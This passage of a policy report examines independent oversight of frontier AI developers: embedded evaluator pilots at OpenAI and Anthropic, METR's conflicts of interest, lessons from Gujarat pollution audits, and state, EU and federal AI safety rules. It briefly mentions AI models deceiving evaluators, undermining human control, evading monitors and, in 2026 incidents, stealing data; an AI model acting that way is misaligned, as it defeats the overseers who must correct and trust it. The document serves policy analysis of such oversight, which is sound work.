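Without publishing the redacted evidence, Anthropic could show it to a second evaluator with no ties to METR and let that evaluator say whether it agreed. The public would then no longer depend on one group's reading of ambiguous data, and rivals would learn nothing about Anthropic's methods. Anthropic could also promise to release most of the evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

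### OpenAI's four agreements

In September, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
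| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring. OpenAI's protocols for these pilots cover conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication.

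Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to its deal with OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

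Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the company's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limited the report, but not what the engineer had said. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it some control over the kind of evidence an embedded evaluator is best placed to gather.

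Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

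The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will examine at least one. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that month that they feared internal models most. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a release. If Transluce's public report mentions no problems with internal models, that won't mean Transluce found none.

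Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for making these agreements voluntarily, but he argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes the omission as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the pilots will lead to something better.

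Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a serious complaint is unlikely to raise it under those conditions.

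OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Altman had promised something broader, though Ahmad's statement may still be true, since an evaluator can have deep access to one training run and no access to anything else.

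The pilots are also short. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI will therefore decide how much access to give Transluce next at about the time Transluce finishes a report on OpenAI.

Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. Even so, Goodfire's work should probably count more as help for OpenAI's safety team than as an outside check on it.

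### The case against METR

When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, he named METR as an example and cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Four days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR is not.

Gyges mainly objects that METR and Anthropic are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant normally can't audit a company run by close friends or former partners. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the accountants' rules, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest.

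Some of the ties are financial. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the research centre that METR split off from in 2023. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

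METR also accepts free tokens, the units by which companies charge for the use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are worth cash, so METR receives valuable support from the companies it assesses even though it refuses their money. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for the November assessment. An evaluator can hardly test a frontier model without running it, but a company could give the tokens to an independent body to distribute.

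Gyges also thinks METR is too small. METR has told journalists that it employs about 35 people, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them test models directly. Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, so METR's staff know that they have to keep the company's goodwill.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, also thinks evaluators depend on companies' goodwill. He told Axios in July that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Some testers said they were getting days to study a model before its release, when they had once had weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and quickly reached its usage limits. Chan thought voluntary access caused these problems, because an evaluator with no right to test a model can't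 insist on more time.

METR has answered some of this criticism. It says that accuracy and impartiality are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It depends on donations but refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which should make it less dependent on any one donor. METR has also said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots that should not be called audits. Gyges's criticism is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison than against METR's own description of its work.

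METR's later record also counts against the strongest version of the criticism, that it only wants to please its friends. After Gyges wrote, METR published the November reviews, in which it disputed Anthropic's claim about the threshold and criticised the company's public wording.

The social ties are still a problem. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, advisers favoured their own side even on a fixed fee. If METR's staff are similar, refusing payment protects them from bias less than it seems to. Disclosing the ties may not help much either, since the advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more after disclosure. But it's hard to say which way the ties would push METR's staff, because many of their friends at Anthropic are frightened of AI and might be pleased by an alarming report about their employer.

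Anthropic could end METR's access, but it announced the arrangement publicly, so investors, journalists and its own staff would ask why METR had left. A company could more easily make the access worse gradually, for example by answering questions slowly or refusing a few important requests. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing every request and its result, as Transluce has promised to do.

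Companies also have security reasons to be careful about whom they let in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so companies can reasonably insist on approved staff and secure devices. A rule that evaluators can't talk privately with an employee in the same building is harder to justify on security grounds.

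### Are they like bank examiners?

US bank regulators station examiners at the largest banks for long periods. Like METR's team at Anthropic, they work with the bank's own records and can talk to the people who make decisions. The legal position is very different:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The regulator | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who pays | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
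| What they may see | The law entitles them to the bank's records | What Anthropic agrees to show them |
| Who controls publication | The regulator, which keeps most findings confidential | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Who can end the arrangement | The regulator | Anthropic |

Bank regulators can also question staff under oath, fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. Examiners can refer cases of wrongdoing to prosecutors, and everyone at the bank knows it. Gyges adds that examiners will send bank employees to prison, but prosecutors and courts do that. METR can only publish its findings, so if Anthropic ignored a warning, METR would have to rely on someone else to act.

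METR does have one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can tell outsiders what it found. Depositors rarely learn what examiners think of their bank. Even a heavily redacted METR report is more useful than a confidential one to readers deciding whether to believe a company's safety research.

Legal power doesn't guarantee independence either. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. She said her superiors pressed her in 2012 to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest, and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. Examiners who spend years inside a bank can also come to see things as its employees do, and regulators rotate them partly for that reason. The same could happen to METR's staff at Anthropic, some of whom had friends there from the start.

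Bank examiners also have agreed standards to apply, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this risk are rarely precise enough for anyone to prove wrong. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. If Cotra is right, evaluators with every power that bank examiners have would still have to rely on judgement for the most important questions.

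### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about how to make auditors independent comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the others under the old one. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

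At the 233 plants, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technical staff then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to these repeat measurements.

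The researchers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, and found that the ordinary audits were largely false. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as we would expect if they had picked numbers that would let their clients pass.

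Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. This is the most interesting result for AI because it shows that the same people reported differently when their incentives changed.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest fall relative to the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it had accurate figures.

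The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment, for example, might have done little without the repeat checks, because randomly assigned auditors could still save money by inventing readings.

### What AI evaluation could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Each frontier developer could pay a levy to an independent body, which would choose evaluators and pay for their staff and computing. At Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, a 0.1% levy on the company would raise about $67 million a year, nearly as much as METR raised from all its donors in six months. Evaluators would no longer have to take free tokens from the company they were assessing or worry about a donor's investments, but they would still depend on the company for access.

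Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors, which Gujarat had. In AI, only a few organisations can assess a frontier model's alignment, and they specialise in different methods. If an independent body chose among them at random, a company might get an evaluator with no experience of the kind of work it needed. Most people with the right skills have also worked for an AI company, have friends at one, or might want a job there later, so banning everyone with such a tie could leave nobody to do the evaluations.

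The body could instead choose at random what evaluators examine. METR studied only parts of Anthropic's August risk report closely. If the body picked some sections at random each time, Anthropic would have to prepare every section as if METR were about to examine it. A random check might also have uncovered the gap in the company's biological weapons filters. An ordinary auditor could do that kind of check, leaving specialists free for questions only they can answer.

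A second team could check many test results by rerunning a random sample of a company's published tests on the same model, using secure equipment at the company's offices. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody can check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low by repeating a measurement. But evaluators could make predictions that others can score later, such as how often a model will try to get around its monitors over the next six months. An evaluator that was regularly too optimistic would then find it harder to get the next assignment.

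In Gujarat, a truthful audit mattered because the regulator could close a plant. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can report to a regulator with that power. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but its members are directors of a nonprofit with a large stake in the company.

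## What do laws require, and what would proposed laws add?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union require frontier developers to report on their models' dangers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The American laws mostly make companies disclose what they know. Only the EU's law gives a regulator the power to have a dangerous model withdrawn.

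| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and its code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
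| Outside check | None required | None required | A yearly audit | Outside evaluators for most new models, under the code |
| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | Relies on general labour law | Protects employees who raise safety concerns | Protects workers and contractors who report breaches |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

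### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

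SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so a company that invents a reassuring result is breaking the law. A company can redact trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. That description helps readers notice what the company removed, but it doesn't tell them which tests the company never ran.

The duty to follow the framework is the part of SB 53 most likely to make a safety team's findings affect decisions. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented this.

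Lawmakers weakened the bill shortly before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists the late changes. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final text, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Companies therefore probably didn't have to report most of the 2026 break-ins, in which models stole data but hurt nobody.

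Another change requires developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, but the summaries are confidential. Officials may therefore know more than the public about the models that most worried the employees who spoke to Axios.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, which describes a safety team well. An employer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors every quarter what people have reported through it, so directors would hear of a reported problem even if the chief executive didn't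 want them to.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed SB 53's secure reporting channel and its duty to inform staff of their rights, but found the protections inadequate. Lawmakers had removed protection for contractors, who often do the testing. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger is covered only by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

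The RAISE Act that New York lawmakers first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They repealed that text in 2026 and replaced it with rules close to California's. The current version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also lets a state office write more detailed rules. It has no section on whistleblowers, so staff must rely on New York's general labour law, which covers contractors as well as employees.

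Illinois went further than either state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor must be independent and experienced and receive all the necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds that companies must publish redacted versions of the yearly reports. But the audits assess whether the company complied with the law, and a company could comply fully and still have a dangerous model. The company also hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced mostly false readings.

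### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce any risks that could spread across society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

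Signatories send the EU's AI Office a full framework and a report on each model. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early enough and found no one suitable. A regulator sees more under this system than in California, but the public sees less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce a risk.

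The code is unusual because it covers the working conditions of safety staff. Signatories agree to give the people who assess risks enough independence, and suitable incentives, to encourage unbiased assessments. They also agree to provide enough staff and computing power for the work. If such a rule had applied in 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team would have had a stronger case for its computing power. But "enough" is vague, so a company can easily claim to have complied.

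Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, commission its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The fines can be large. For Meta, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion. But the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use its powers. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model used only inside the company.

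EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, in some cases even if they go public, for example when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. It offers much less protection to a researcher in San Francisco, where many safety teams work.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of Altman.

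The two-page document sets out four layers of control, similar to the three lines of defence used in banking. Companies pledged to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outsider check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes most of the text, each company agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are operating as intended.

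None of the four pledges specifies who chooses or pays the evaluator, what the evaluator can see, or whether the public will learn the results. The evaluator reports to the board committee. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so it's unclear how independent such a committee could be.

Nothing enforces the Accord. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the Accord says lawmakers might eventually make its measures law. It may still have some effect, because a company will look bad if it ignores a pledge its leader signed in public. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its agreements with outside evaluators in November, but Altman had already promised something broader, so we can't tell how much difference the Accord made.

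### Amodei's five principles

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what each would require.

The first proposal would require a company to assess the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. At present, a company can avoid some scrutiny by not releasing a model. If the same duties applied before release, that advantage would disappear.

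Under the second, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. This would change leaders' incentives the most. A favourable verdict from their own safety team would no longer be enough to launch, because they would also have to convince someone who didn't profit from it. If a sloppy internal test missed a problem, the company would probably lose time later.

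The third would require every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has. A company could no longer end that access because it disliked a report, and companies that have never let evaluators in would have to admit them.

The fourth would limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, for example by requiring a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. The fifth would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Delay hurts a company mainly because rivals can use the time to overtake it, so a delay that applies to everyone hurts each company much less. A safety team could then recommend waiting without putting its employer at a disadvantage.

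But someone would have to measure the pace. Even with private data, METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up by anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions it made. Anthropic also rewrote its own threshold for faster research twice in five months. If a legal limit depended on such a number, companies would have strong reasons to argue for the assumptions that suited them.

### What Anthropic asked for in private

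Critics had accused Anthropic of supporting regulation in public while weakening bills in private, and until October outsiders had little chance to check. Then Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It can be compared with what Amodei wrote six weeks later:

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department, with no licence or standards | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
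| Stopping a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | The government can block it through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | States can go further in most areas |

The draft also set a high bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), there had to be a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a danger would have had 72 hours to report it.

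Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might have made it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The court would have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the model might harm people if it were not blocked. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

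After its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic had some reason to fear a government that could block models at will. A court hearing would protect companies from political retaliation, but it would also protect a company whose model was dangerous, and the draft did little to distinguish the two cases.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were so new. That plausibly explains why the draft had no speed limit, but not why it had no licensing of evaluators, which a rival bill already included. The essay may show that Anthropic changed its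 position after the criticism, or it may describe an ideal that the company won't insist on. The revised bill should make clear which of these is true.

### Licensed auditors

The rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under the discussion draft they released in June, large developers would hire auditors from organisations that the federal government licensed and supervised. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that companies that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day.

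Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors without standards to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. An auditor that could lose its licence for missing obvious problems would have a reason to turn down a client who wanted a lenient report. But the developer would still choose among the licensed firms, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more work until the government caught it. The Gujarat results suggest that lawmakers should let the regulator assign auditors as well as license them, and should fund repeat checks.

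### Whistleblower bills, liability and public money

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a breach of federal law, a serious security weakness or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report to their employer, a federal agency or Congress. Anyone who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

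The bill would have helped with the problem that OpenAI's old exit agreements created, at least for reports to the authorities. It might also affect managers' decisions even when nobody reports anything, because a manager who knows that any of 50 people could safely tell Congress about a result has less reason to suppress it. The bill wouldn't help a researcher whose concern was too general to count as a specific danger, such as a belief that the whole company is moving too fast.

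Under ordinary negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care must pay for the harm it causes. This brings the company's interests closer to the public's, because harming people could reduce its profits. A safety team can then argue for a delay on financial grounds. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes any law that would weaken this liability, and says that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

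Victims of an AI-assisted attack might struggle to prove which model the attacker used, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its own value. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to find out how dangerous a model is before setting premiums. But insurers have little data on catastrophic AI risks, so early premiums would be largely guesses.

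Public funding would pay researchers outside the companies to look for the same dangers, though it would leave the companies' incentives mostly unchanged. A company is less likely to understate a problem if a university might soon publish the true figure. California's SB 53 takes a modest step by providing for a consortium to design a public computing platform called CalCompute, though lawmakers have to approve the money separately. Britain went further in 2023, when its government put £100 million into a team that became the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models with its own staff. Even with funding for computing power, public researchers could test unreleased models only with the companies' permission or under a law that gave them the right.

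### Do regulators know enough?

Companies pay AI experts far more than governments do, so a regulator may not understand the models it is supposed to judge. It could then block a safe model or approve a dangerous one because the paperwork looked good.

Governments already have some expertise. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported in May that the federal government had agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to conduct voluntary reviews of their new models before release. A regulator can also hire licensed specialists, or charge companies fees to cover higher salaries. Some failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, take little expertise to find.

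Even companies don't have settled tests for deception or loss of control. A law that fixed today's tests in place would soon be out of date, so a regulator needs the power to update its standards. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards. The power to update standards would also let a later administration weaken them, which is a risk with any flexible rule.

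### Can companies write rules that suit them?

Lawmakers depend on companies for information about the technology, and companies can use this dependence to shape the rules, as Anthropic tried to do with its draft. But obvious signs of influence can mislead. Advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, and the list of late changes doesn't show which ones companies asked for.

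Some rules that suit a careful company also protect the public, so a company's support for a rule isn't a good reason to reject it. It's more useful to ask what the rule would stop the company from doing. SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. A government power to block Anthropic's training runs would restrict it much more. Publishing draft bills also helps. Within days of the leak, critics had found problems that congressional offices might have missed, and Anthropic had promised to revise its text.

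### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A strict duty to disclose dangers may lead a company to test less if disclosure would hurt it, because it can't disclose a danger it never looked for. It is most likely to skip the tests that might find something embarrassing, which are often the most useful.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. A test that would find it costs $2 million, and fixing it costs $10 million. If nobody finds the flaw, it has a 20% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $200 million. Without the test, the company expects to lose 10% × 20% × $200 million, or $4 million. With the test, it expects to spend $2 million plus 10% × $10 million, or $3 million, so it runs the test.

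Now suppose the law makes the company announce any flaw it finds, even after fixing it, and that the announcement costs $25 million in lost sales and lawsuits. This adds 10% × $25 million, or $2.5 million, to the expected cost of testing. Testing now costs $5.5 million and ignorance still costs $4 million, so a company that cares only about money skips the test. Two other rules would restore the incentive:

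| Rule | Expected cost with the test | Expected cost without it | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | $3 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Announce any flaw found | $5.5 million | $4 million | No |
| Report flaws privately to a regulator, at a cost of $5 million | $3.5 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Announce any flaw found, but pay double for an accident if it didn't test | $5.5 million | $8 million | Yes |

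The private report keeps its contents from the public, at least for a while, but staff may write more candidly for officials than for journalists. That makes the confidentiality of California's internal-use assessments easier to defend. Doubling the damages keeps the disclosure but requires a court to decide later what the company should have tested.

Lawmakers could also require the test. This works well for a simple check, such as whether a filter is switched on. It works less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, because testers who don't want to find any can stop early or give the model poor tools. Those tests also need an outsider who can judge how hard the company tried or run the test again.

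American chemical companies faced a similar choice. A 1976 law requires them to tell the Environmental Protection Agency about any evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but doesn't require them to look for it. In 1991 the agency offered to limit penalties to $1 million per company for those that turned in studies they should already have reported. Companies handed over more than 10,000. The duty to disclose clearly hadn't stopped them from doing a lot of research, but they hadn't reported these studies until the agency limited the penalties.

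### Federal law against state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to block state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. Later proposals offer something in exchange for preemption. The June version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, but not those on how people use AI.

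Supporters of preemption want a single national standard, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and could face 50 different sets of rules. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could handle transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection better, and said that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling and called this a "generational mistake". Carson's argument that states act as a backstop has some force, because California passed SB 53 while Congress did nothing.

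Amodei's essay also says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, although Anthropic's October draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. The public's loss from an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal law with licensed auditors would be a good exchange for Illinois's audits, which don't begin until 2028. A law with self-registered evaluators and no power to update the standards would probably be a bad exchange, because only Congress could correct it.

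Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, saying that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.
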